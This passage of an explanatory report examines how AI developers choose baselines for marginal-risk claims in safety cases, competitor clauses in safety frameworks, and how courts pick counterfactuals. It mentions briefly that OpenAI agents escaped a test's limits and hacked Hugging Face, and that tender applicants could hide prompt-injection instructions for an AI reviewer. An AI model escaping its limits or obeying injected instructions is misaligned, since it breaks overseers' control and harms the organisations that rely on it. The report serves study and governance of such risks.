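# Judging Selective Counterfactual Comparisons in AI Safety Cases and Incident Reviews

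## Safety cases and the comparisons they rest on

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often defend the safety of a system by comparing it with something else. They may say that a self-driving taxi crashes less often than human drivers do, or that a chatbot gives a would-be attacker nothing that a web search would not. These are counterfactual comparisons, or claims about how a system's result differs from what would have happened under some alternative, called the baseline. Many such comparisons are sound, and some decisions require one. But a system usually has several plausible baselines, the developer usually chooses among them, and that choice can change the conclusion.

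Claims of this kind appear most formally in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

### What goes into a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement about a system that is either true or false, and evidence as the test results, data and similar records that establish facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. Suppose the claim is that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, and the evidence is that it failed fifty hacking exercises. The argument must explain why the model would also fail at a real attack, which requires that the exercises were no harder than real attacks, that the testers gave the model good tools, and that nobody will make it much more capable after release.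 If any of these is false, the evidence does not support the claim, however carefully the testers ran the exercises.

A thorough safety case lists its defeaters, the safety engineers' term for facts that would undo a claim. The worked case for a coding agent in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this. It also shows how much the claim depends on the decision at hand, which was whether to fund more work. Its claim is therefore that a deployment case will be achievable once the controls exist and tests confirm that they work, not that the agent is safe to deploy now.

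*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose systems, describes two further components. A case must state its scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, and its objectives, meaning what counts as safe enough. The paper sketches a case for a model that anyone can use with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to do such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes capability tests, a report from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how far users could improve it after release. The developer writes the case, a reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides. All of them assume the system is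 unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates safety cases to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator was to set the safety goal and leave the operator, who knows the plant best, to argue how it meets that goal. In Britain, the railways followed after the King's Cross escalator fire and the Clapham derailment, offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. Aviation and defence also use safety cases.

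Safety cases have a weaker record than their pedigree suggests. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review highlighted how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Habli and his co-authors favour the method but concede that industries adopt it because it looks sensible and that robust evidence of its effect is lacking.

AI developers and governments have nonetheless taken up safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research agenda in 2024. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe this uptake and object to its form. In the older industries, a safety case starts with the first design work and continues until the system goes out of service, while the AI versions mostly justify a finished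 model at release. This affects comparisons because a developer often turns down a safer design long before release, and a case that begins at release has no obvious place to mention it.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the usual baselines

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies to AI an international standard that defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Absolute risk is the total, with no baseline subtracted. Older industries often set limits on absolute risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American aviation, which limits the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and below one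 in a million as broadly acceptable.

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a system and the risk under a chosen baseline. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a framework from the Australian research agency CSIRO, write it as a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk of the new system − risk of the baseline

A positive result means added risk. In MARIA each "risk" is a list of separate quantities (safety, fairness, privacy, security, cost and others), so a new system can be better on one and worse on another. Under the framework, evaluators may rank one system above another only if it is no worse on any dimension they selected and better on at least one. Otherwise they must call the two incomparable and specify what further tests would settle the comparison.

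Six baselines are common. A developer may compare a system with no system, with older tools such as a search engine, with a human doing the same job, with the system's previous version, or with a rival's product. The sixth baseline, which a developer has the least reason to mention, is the same system with an available safeguard added.

The choice of baseline has effects beyond a single product. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with models already on the market can be informative, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially, because each release raises the level of risk against which the next is judged. Ziosi and her co-authors describe the same worry as the "boiling frog".

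For some risks, marginal risk equals absolute risk because the risk without AI is zero. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk of a cyberattack first without language models and then with them, but notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline.

How a developer expresses the difference also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) usually recommends using marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, but says the increase must be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

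### One chatbot, five alternatives

Imagine a chatbot that answers medical questions. Count as a serious error any consultation after which the person does something badly wrong, such as staying at home with the symptoms of a stroke. The chatbot leads to 12 serious errors per 10,000 consultations. The same 10,000 people with the same questions would have fared differently elsewhere:

| Alternative | Serious errors per 10,000 | Chatbot's difference |
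|---|---|---|
| No advice | 30 | 18 fewer |
| Web search | 20 | 8 fewer |
| Previous version of the chatbot | 15 | 3 fewer |
| Nurse phone line | 8 | 4 more |
| Same chatbot, safeguard switched on | 5 | 7 more |

The chatbot's absolute risk of serious error is 12 per 10,000 whichever comparison is used. The developer can truthfully say that it cuts serious errors by 60% compared with no advice, 40% compared with a web search and 20% compared with last year's version. A critic can reply, just as truthfully, that it makes 50% more serious errors than a nurse and more than twice as many as it would with the safeguard on.

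A comparison is selective if its baseline favours the system and was picked from several defensible ones without a stated reason. An advertisement that gives only the web-search figure makes a selective comparison, but the same figure may not be selective if a reason is given for using it. Suppose the service runs at night in a district where the nurse line closes at six. Most callers would otherwise have turned to a search engine, so a health authority deciding whether to offer the chatbot there should look at the 8 errors it avoids. If the authority plans to shut the nurse line to save money, the relevant figure is the 4 errors the chatbot adds.

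Users rarely all have the same alternative. Suppose that everyone who consults the chatbot would otherwise have either searched the web or phoned a nurse, and that the error rates hold for both groups. If half would have phoned the nurse, the baseline is 14 errors and the chatbot is an improvement. If three-quarters would have phoned, the baseline is 11 and the chatbot does harm on balance. At two-thirds, the chatbot makes no difference to the number of errors. So whether the marginal risk is positive or negative depends on what users would otherwise have done, which can't be learned by testing the chatbot alone.

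The safeguard is a different sort of alternative because it does not depend on where the users would otherwise have gone. The developer could switch it on tomorrow. There might still be a decent reason to leave it off, perhaps because it makes the chatbot decline some questions and the users it turns away go back to searching the web. But on these numbers, it would have to turn away nearly half of the users before its advantage disappeared. A developer who has this defence can state it so that a reviewer can check the arithmetic.

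### Why some comparison is usually unavoidable

For rare harms, developers often cannot drop baselines and report absolute risk instead. The sketch by Buhl and her co-authors, for example, sets a limit of one chance in ten million per year. A developer relying on observation alone would need about 30 million years of operation without a disaster to be 95% confident of meeting it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that data on such improbable, severe harms are sparse or absent, and that the usual substitute, structured expert judgement, is little explored for frontier AI.

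Common harms can be hard to count too, because evaluators often lack the right answers to check a system against. Chen and colleagues sort the reasons into four:

- Some answers are unknowable. Nobody can observe what a defendant held in jail would have done on bail.
- Some arrive years late, as when a supplier that won a contract turns out to be fraudulent.
- Some cost too much, such as having three experts spend five hours on every document.
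- Some are withheld, because an organisation would rather not measure how accurate its own staff are.

There is a second reason for comparing. When an AI system would replace an existing process, rejecting it leaves the old process running, with whatever errors that process makes. The decision-maker is therefore choosing between two risks and needs a figure for each.

Lee and colleagues published a pattern for safety cases of this sort. Its top claim is marginal, meaning that the new system is at least as safe as a named comparator for a named task. The developer must define the comparator, show that it and the new system faced the same tasks and data, explain why it is an appropriate reference, and decide in advance how large a shortfall would be tolerable.

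Lee and colleagues apply the pattern to government tenders, where two officials normally score each bid independently. In the pilot, OpenAI's model GPT-4o replaced one of them. It worked from the scoring rules and was not trained on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with people. On 200 synthetic tender cases, average inconsistency was 3.0% for pairs of two humans and 2.8% for pairs of one human and one AI. The marginal risk was therefore −0.2 percentage points, and they conclude that the department can safely adopt the system.

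The baseline is fair because it is the process the AI would replace, and procurement policy already accepts it. But the improvement is slight. If the rates are shares of cases, they amount to 6 and 5.6 cases out of 200, a difference of less than half a case, which supports only the claim that the new process is "about as consistent as before". Consistency also doesn't show that the decisions are correct, since two reviewers with the same bias can agree perfectly. The 5% acceptance limit is also weaker than it seems. The pattern calls for a limit on the difference between the two processes, but the case study applies the limit to the new process's own rate, so the new process could have passed even if inconsistency had risen from 3.0% to almost 5%.

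A similar trial in the MARIA paper, by an overlapping team, had a less clear result. An AI model again replaced one of two human reviewers. The AI and the humans generally agreed with each other less than the humans agreed among themselves. Scores shifted slightly in ways that might favour large vendors, and the new workflow was faster but open to prompt injection, in which an applicant hides instructions to the AI inside a document. Under MARIA's own rule, the two workflows are therefore incomparable. The assessment also assumed from the start that the two-human process carried tolerable risk and that the AI would bring no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that organisations usually accept an existing process because it has not failed badly or because nothing better exists, and seldom because anyone has measured it. Showing that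 a new system is "no worse" than such a baseline therefore leaves its actual risk unknown.

Few safety cases are even this explicit. Across 112 studies, Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims often rely on a "no worse than" baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is or setting a numerical limit. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations of models that anyone can download still do not systematically compare them with existing tools and proprietary models. MARIA's remedy takes little work. Evaluators declare their baselines, report the difference from each one separately, and publish a short summary with every release.

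### Looking forward and looking back

A safety case informs a decision that someone has yet to make about thousands or millions of future uses, so average rates are the right evidence for it. An incident review examines one past event to determine what would have happened on that occasion if something had been different.

Suppose a man with chest pain consults the chatbot one evening, reads that he should rest, and dies. The developer replies, correctly, that the chatbot causes fewer serious errors than a web search. That comparison is very little help in judging his death, because the chatbot's 12 errors need not fall on the same people as the web's 20, and a search might have sent this man to hospital. A reviewer needs to know whether the nurse line was open, whether he would have phoned it, why the safeguard was off, and what it would have done with his message. For questions of this kind,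 courts ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's wrongful conduct.

Officials tend to need both kinds of answer at once. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the British AI minister. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked what the government had concluded from the incident and how confident it was in the tests that developers run before release.

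British law does not require safety cases or incident reviews for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of mandatory incident reporting. While those gaps remain, a developer in Britain can choose whether to publish a comparison and what to compare against.

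## What AI developers compare their models with

Many leading AI developers have published a safety framework, a document in which the company states which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what protections it will add if it finds them. In October 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, counted thirteen. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of them refer, openly or by implication, to the risk that competitors' models already pose. The wording in force at the time was:

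| Developer and version | Operative words | What the comparison affects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Protections, if a rival reaches the same threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | Protections, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |
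| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" | Security, which may be lower for a model without such capabilities if the other models have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | Whether a model counts as a critical risk |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "over and above currently available tools and information" | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
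| Amazon, February 2025 | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Whether a model crosses a danger threshold |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can use the comparison to reduce the protection that a dangerous model gets. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use it earlier, to help decide whether a model counts as dangerous.

An early comparison can have a larger effect. Suppose Meta's model and a rival's could each guide a novice through the same attack. The attack could then happen without Meta's model, so by Meta's definition that model is not a critical risk. If the rival applied the same definition to its own model, neither model would count as critical. Courts also face this problem, which is known as overdetermination. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

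Microsoft's wording covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. A Microsoft model's measured uplift, or how much using it improves a person's performance, can therefore shrink when another company releases an open-weight model, even if the Microsoft model has not changed. Amazon's example of an existing tool is internet search, a baseline that changes more slowly.

Most of these clauses are recent. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. Google DeepMind moved partly the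 other way in September 2025, when it dropped a sentence that made its use of its own protocols depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, though it kept the comparison for security.

### The case for looking at rivals

Marginal risk became a common idea in AI policy during a dispute over open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked how much risk such models add beyond what people can already do with existing technology. They proposed that anyone warning of a misuse should describe the threat, establish how large the risk already is and how well current defences cope, and only then estimate what an open model adds. They applied this test to the research of the time and found that it was insufficient to show whether open models added much risk or little.

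Their main baseline was older technology. A comparison with rivals' current models needs a further argument, which Anthropic has made most fully. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version it still listed as current in December, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July.

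Anthropic argues that society bears the combined risk from all developers, so one developer's promise to make its own models acceptably safe may achieve little. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. OpenAI makes the narrower point that if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, this raises the baseline risk in the world and limits how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

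For some dangers, developers are plainly right to compare their model with those already available. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models and an attacker needs help from only one. If four of the models have no protections, the fifth company's protections won't stop the attacker, however much it spends on them. Protections can also take considerable resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. Williams and colleagues find the same reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many others already hold may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories work under strict regulation. Williams and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures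 because a competitor has killed more passengers.

All five companies can use this argument at once. Each can correctly say that its own restraint would change little, yet the total risk stays high. The argument is therefore a good reason for common rules, but it can't show that the total risk is acceptable until those rules exist. Both Anthropic and OpenAI ask for common rules. Anthropic wants third parties to decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among laboratories together with government intervention.

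Comparing a model with rivals' models also takes those rivals as given. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Yet Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), its first under the new policy, lists ways in which the company may be speeding up the development of those systems. Competitors can train on the outputs of its models, which it forbids and tries to prevent. They can also infer from its products which methods work, and its commercial success draws investment into the whole field. Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether acceleration raises or lowers risk overall, but calls these effects a meaningful caveat to its conclusions. If a developer helped bring about the dangerous rival it now compares itself with, it is responsible for part of the baseline risk, and subtracting the whole baseline understates its contribution.

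### Fixed and moving baselines

*Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) distinguishes two baselines that the phrase "marginal risk" tends to blur. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI models, such as one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline is a world that already contains the riskiest available models. Only the post-AI baseline rises when someone releases a riskier model.

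Suppose a rule allows any release that is no more than 10% riskier than the riskiest model already on the market, and ten releases in a row each use the full allowance. All ten pass, but the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the model at the start (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59). Risk had already doubled by the eighth release. If the rule had instead allowed a 50% rise over a fixed starting point, the fifth release would have failed, because it was 61% riskier than the starting point.

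This compounding is the basis of the "boiling frog" worry, and it can happen without anyone lying or miscalculating. It also doesn't require one company to make all ten releases. If four companies each release three models a year and each compares its models with the riskiest one available, the industry can take twelve 10% steps in a year and finish with 3.1 times the starting risk. Mistakes compound in the same way. If developers believe each step adds 10% when it adds 15%, ten steps multiply the risk by about four.

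A fixed baseline has the drawback of becoming outdated. A company deciding in 2026 whether to release a model cannot return the world to 2023, so a comparison with 2023 exaggerates what withholding the model would achieve. The post-AI baseline is the right one for estimating what a single release changes, while the pre-AI baseline is right for estimating how much a series of releases has changed in total. Readers cannot work out that total if a developer reports only the post-AI figure.

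Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for one of its most serious thresholds, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 the threshold was an ability to "significantly help" groups such as moderately funded teams with expert backing. Since a revision in May, the company has asked whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Without this footnote, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold because a team could get the same help from a rival's 2026 model and so would not "otherwise" need the specialist.

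A developer crosses the threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI brings about a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Anthropic defines this acceleration as double each of two baselines, the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of using it each triple in an ordinary year, effective scale grows ninefold. At double that pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as in two ordinary years.

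The two tests can give different results. Suppose progress once ran at ten units a year and would by now have slowed to four because the easy ideas are used up, but AI assistance has brought it back to ten. Progress is then two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than it was before. Anthropic considered a case like this in July 2026 and decided that it would not cross the threshold, because the threshold exists to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady overall pace is a reason to expect that pace to continue. Because the company states this reason and ties it to the threshold's purpose, the comparison isn't selective. Anyone who wants to know how far AI research already depends on AI still needs the counterfactual figure.

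### When a rival's model cancels out one's own

A competitor clause depends on the claim that lowering a company's own protections would leave the total risk about the same. To establish this, the company must show that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that matching them would add little risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably show the first two. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections even though its tests had not settled whether the model needed them. It would know less about a competitor's model, and even less about the competitor's protections, because some are secret and others take effect before release and leave no visible trace. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'.

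Even with perfect information, the third step depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, the GovAI team lists conditions under which a rival's unprotected model cancels out one's own contribution:

- **Awareness.** Would-be attackers know that the rival's model exists and can help them.
- **Low switching costs.** They can move to it easily. This is probably true in most cases, but a downloadable model may need hardware and skills that a chatbot account does not.
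- **No complementarity.** Using both models together gives attackers no extra help. The team thinks this unlikely to hold, since models with different strengths can do more in combination than either can alone.

Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a biological weapon, and one company's model would give it. If all 100 know about that model and can run it, a second company that drops its protections doesn't increase the number of people who can get help. But if 30 of them have never heard of the first model or can't get it to work, and they have accounts with the second company, dropping the protections gives those 30 help they didn't have. If the two models complement each other, the other 70 also become more dangerous. A company that justifies weaker protections by pointing to a rival's model therefore needs evidence about which models attackers know about and can use, and no test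 of either model provides that.

An attacker needs only one unsafe model, but accidental harm grows with the number of users because a model's mistakes affect whoever is using it. The medical chatbot from the previous section made 12 serious errors per 10,000 consultations with its safeguard off and 5 with it on. Suppose a rival runs the same chatbot without the safeguard for a million consultations a year, causing 1,200 serious errors, while the developer handles another million with the safeguard on, causing 500. If the developer also turns the safeguard off, its 700 extra errors add to the rival's, and the total rises from 1,700 to 2,400. Williams and colleagues give bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and harm to users' mental health as examples of risks that grow with the number of users.

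They think the excuse is weaker still for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot stop it. If two independent models each have a 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%. Two escaped systems might also exchange code or amplify each other's behaviour, which could raise the combined risk above the sum of their separate risks.

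OpenAI anticipated part of this criticism. Its April 2025 clause allows an adjustment only if it can "rigorously confirm" that the rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. To avoid a race to the bottom, it promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and to share information that supports this claim.

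These are real constraints, and the promise to stay above the rival prevents companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. But it still lets them all fall to nearly the rival's level. Suppose protections could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and the rival at 40. The promise alone would let OpenAI, and a third company with the same rule, drop to 41. The least careful developer would then have set the standard for the other two, even though nobody had gone below 40. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase.

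Figures of this sort are usually missing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively, and they value an explicit tolerance partly because it makes such weakening visible. If a company stated a limit on total risk, repeated 10% steps would eventually reach it, perhaps at the seventh or eighth step.

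### How Anthropic now handles the comparison

For each capability threshold, Anthropic's current policy sets out what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

The two columns differ more for some dangers than for others. Anthropic expects to meet its own industry-wide standard for known chemical and biological weapons and for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, but doesn't guarantee it. It doesn't say this about novel weapons or automated AI research. For automated research, the industry-wide standard would require a strong argument that the models couldn't significantly help a malicious insider cause a catastrophe, even one with the highest level of access, including the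 chief executive. The company's own plan is to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish its findings for outside review.

The gap between the columns is partly a retreat and partly a disclosure. Anthropic no longer promises to reduce its own risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do. But it has published an absolute standard against which anyone can measure its conduct, and a company that talked only about marginal risk would have no reason to do that.

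The policy also limits how the company may use the marginal argument. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it must acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its marginal contribution is small. If it concludes that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and defends going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must also describe how its models and protections compare with those of competitors, how that comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need the agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's governance, to approve the report.

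The February 2026 report rates both the marginal and the absolute risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", so the choice of baseline does not change the conclusion. But that label is broad enough to cover two quite different levels of risk. Anthropic also uses "absolute" in an unusual sense, to mean the risk that would exist if every developer had models and practices like its own. This test is useful because a developer cannot excuse its own risk by pointing to others that behave worse. However, it is hypothetical, and the actual total includes the risk from developers that do behave worse.

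Comparisons with rivals can also raise standards, and an appendix to the policy uses them this way. Its two firmest commitments apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. A weaker commitment covers all models. When a competitor introduces a markedly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

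In the remaining case, which is the one Anthropic's own argument is about, competitors are close behind and have weak protections. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in.

### Whether developers have used these clauses

The public would learn of some uses of a competitor clause. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, and Anthropic must publish its reasoning if it relies on marginal risk in the circumstances its policy describes. A comparison built into a threshold, as at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, is much less visible. If a company decides that its model adds little to what is already available, the model never counts as dangerous under the threshold, so the company never reaches a point where it would have to announce a reduction in safeguards.

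The decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI have described publicly mostly did not rest on a rival's weakness. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk low for each of its priority threats, and cited this and the benefits it expects to provide as its reasons for continuing. In July it wrote that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI tightened its safeguards that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, attributes this to the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's highest level of concern for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level and said that stronger safeguards were therefore needed. Constantin reported that OpenAI was also rewriting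 its framework by then, so the April 2025 clause may change.

A developer can also get the effect of such a clause by changing its policy. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed an unconditional commitment because of what competitors might do. Someone at the company, writing in a personal capacity in *responsible scaling policy v3*, points out that earlier versions had always warned of such a revision if other developers did not make similar commitments, but grants that they easily gave the impression of a binding promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the company's practice of covering both absolute and marginal risk, but no longer takes thresholds literally. He expects that if a model technically crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way around it.

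Frameworks and reports can therefore show what rule a company announced and what reasons it gave, but not which comparisons persuaded the decision-makers or what evidence they left out. Outsiders occasionally see more of the evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of automated research using an unredacted version and a good deal of other private data that readers of the public report didn't have. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

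Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, in which the company says it does not think that model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But the appendix on competitors applies to highly capable models that Anthropic has built "or will imminently develop", so the commitments in it may soon take effect, if they have not already. Which commitments would bind the company depends on how close its rivals are and how well they protect their models.

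## How courts decide which alternative counts

A developer writing its own safety case can choose its own baseline, but a company sued over an injury has less freedom because courts have rules about which alternative to consider. Most of these rules belong to tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation for wrongs such as negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Judges developed the rules for fires, road accidents and faulty products, but they apply equally to a company that excuses a danger by pointing to something just as bad.

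According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, lawyers conventionally divide causation into two requirements. The first, "cause in fact," concerns whether the defendant's conduct produced the harm. The second limits which of the resulting harms the defendant must pay for. Courts usually decide cause in fact with the but-for test, which is met if the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's wrongful conduct. The plaintiff (the person suing) normally has to show that the probability of this is above 50%.

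### What replaces the wrongful conduct

The but-for test is incomplete until someone decides what happens instead. A motorist who hit a pedestrian while speeding might otherwise have driven at the limit, driven even faster or taken the train. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, restates a procedure from his own work of 1997 that settles the choice:

1. Identify the injury over which the plaintiff is suing.
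2. Identify the conduct that was supposedly wrongful.
3. Imagine the same events with that conduct corrected just enough to make it lawful, and change nothing else.
4. Ask whether the injury would probably still have happened.

The baseline is therefore the same motorist on the same road, driving at a lawful speed. Grady (2013), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, shows how a court can use this baseline to decide whether speeding caused an injury. Suppose a car doing 45 miles an hour in a school zone hits a child. If it left a 90-foot skid mark, a car at a lawful speed would have stopped in time. But if the child jumped out from behind a bush just in front of the car, only a driver going about one mile an hour could have missed him, and the law doesn't require drivers to go that slowly. The driver was negligent in both cases, but his speeding caused the injury only if a car at a lawful speed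 would have had room to stop.

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer thinks lawyers should state the comparison openly. In *Contrastive Causation in the Law* (2011), he says that a legal claim about causation involves a specific replacement for the cause and another for the effect. The claim is that if the defendant had acted lawfully, the plaintiff "would have met a better fate". On this view, "his speeding broke her leg" is incomplete until both alternatives are stated, as in "driving at 45 rather than 20 led to a broken leg rather than a near miss".

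Acting lawfully is also different from not acting, though both sometimes lead to the same result. *Damages for Privileged Harm* points out that a driver who swerves into oncoming traffic would have done no harm by staying in his lane, so a court could just as well imagine him off the road. In other cases, a defendant who obeyed the law would still have done some harm. The medical chatbot described earlier made 12 serious errors per 10,000 consultations with its safeguard off and 5 with it on. If the developer had a legal duty to switch the safeguard on, its failure to do so accounts for 7 of the 12 errors. The 20 errors that people make after a web search don't count, because a web search is not a corrected version of the chatbot.

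For one injured user, the same figures give a 58% chance (7 in 12) that the safeguard would have prevented his injury, provided it never causes errors of its own. Statisticians call this chance the probability of necessity. It is just above the legal threshold, but courts are often reluctant to decide a case on a general rate alone, so he would also want the record of his own conversation.

Robertson's procedure rules out comparing the conduct with a worse alternative that nobody proposed. The motorist can't defend himself by saying that he might have been doing 60. Likewise, a developer accused of omitting a safeguard can't defend itself by showing that it could have released the model without testing it.

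Lawyers disagree about what a court should imagine the defendant doing instead of the wrong. In a 2025 minority opinion in the UK Supreme Court, Lord Leggatt said that a court should change the defendant's conduct only as much as compliance requires. If a motorist did 40 in a 30 zone, the court should therefore imagine him doing 30, not 29. In *Loss Counterfactuals*, a study of English private law, Teng (2026) would treat this only as a starting presumption. He argues that compensation should reflect what would really have happened, so either side should be free to prove that the defendant would have done something else. In one case, a council had neglected its poplar trees, but records showed that when it did prune them, it pruned more than the law required. If it had not been negligent, it would probably have done so again. Teng's approach does not automatically exclude a worse alternative,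 but a defendant must prove that it would have happened, not just that it could have.

English courts make exceptions even to this. When the Home Secretary had detained people unlawfully, the government could not avoid damages by arguing that it would have changed the law to permit the detention had it known of the problem. Teng compares this to a losing chess player who rewrites the rules. The comparison would also fit a company that broke its published safety policy and said it would otherwise have amended it. However, breaking a voluntary policy may not be a legal wrong.

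### The plaintiff names the precaution

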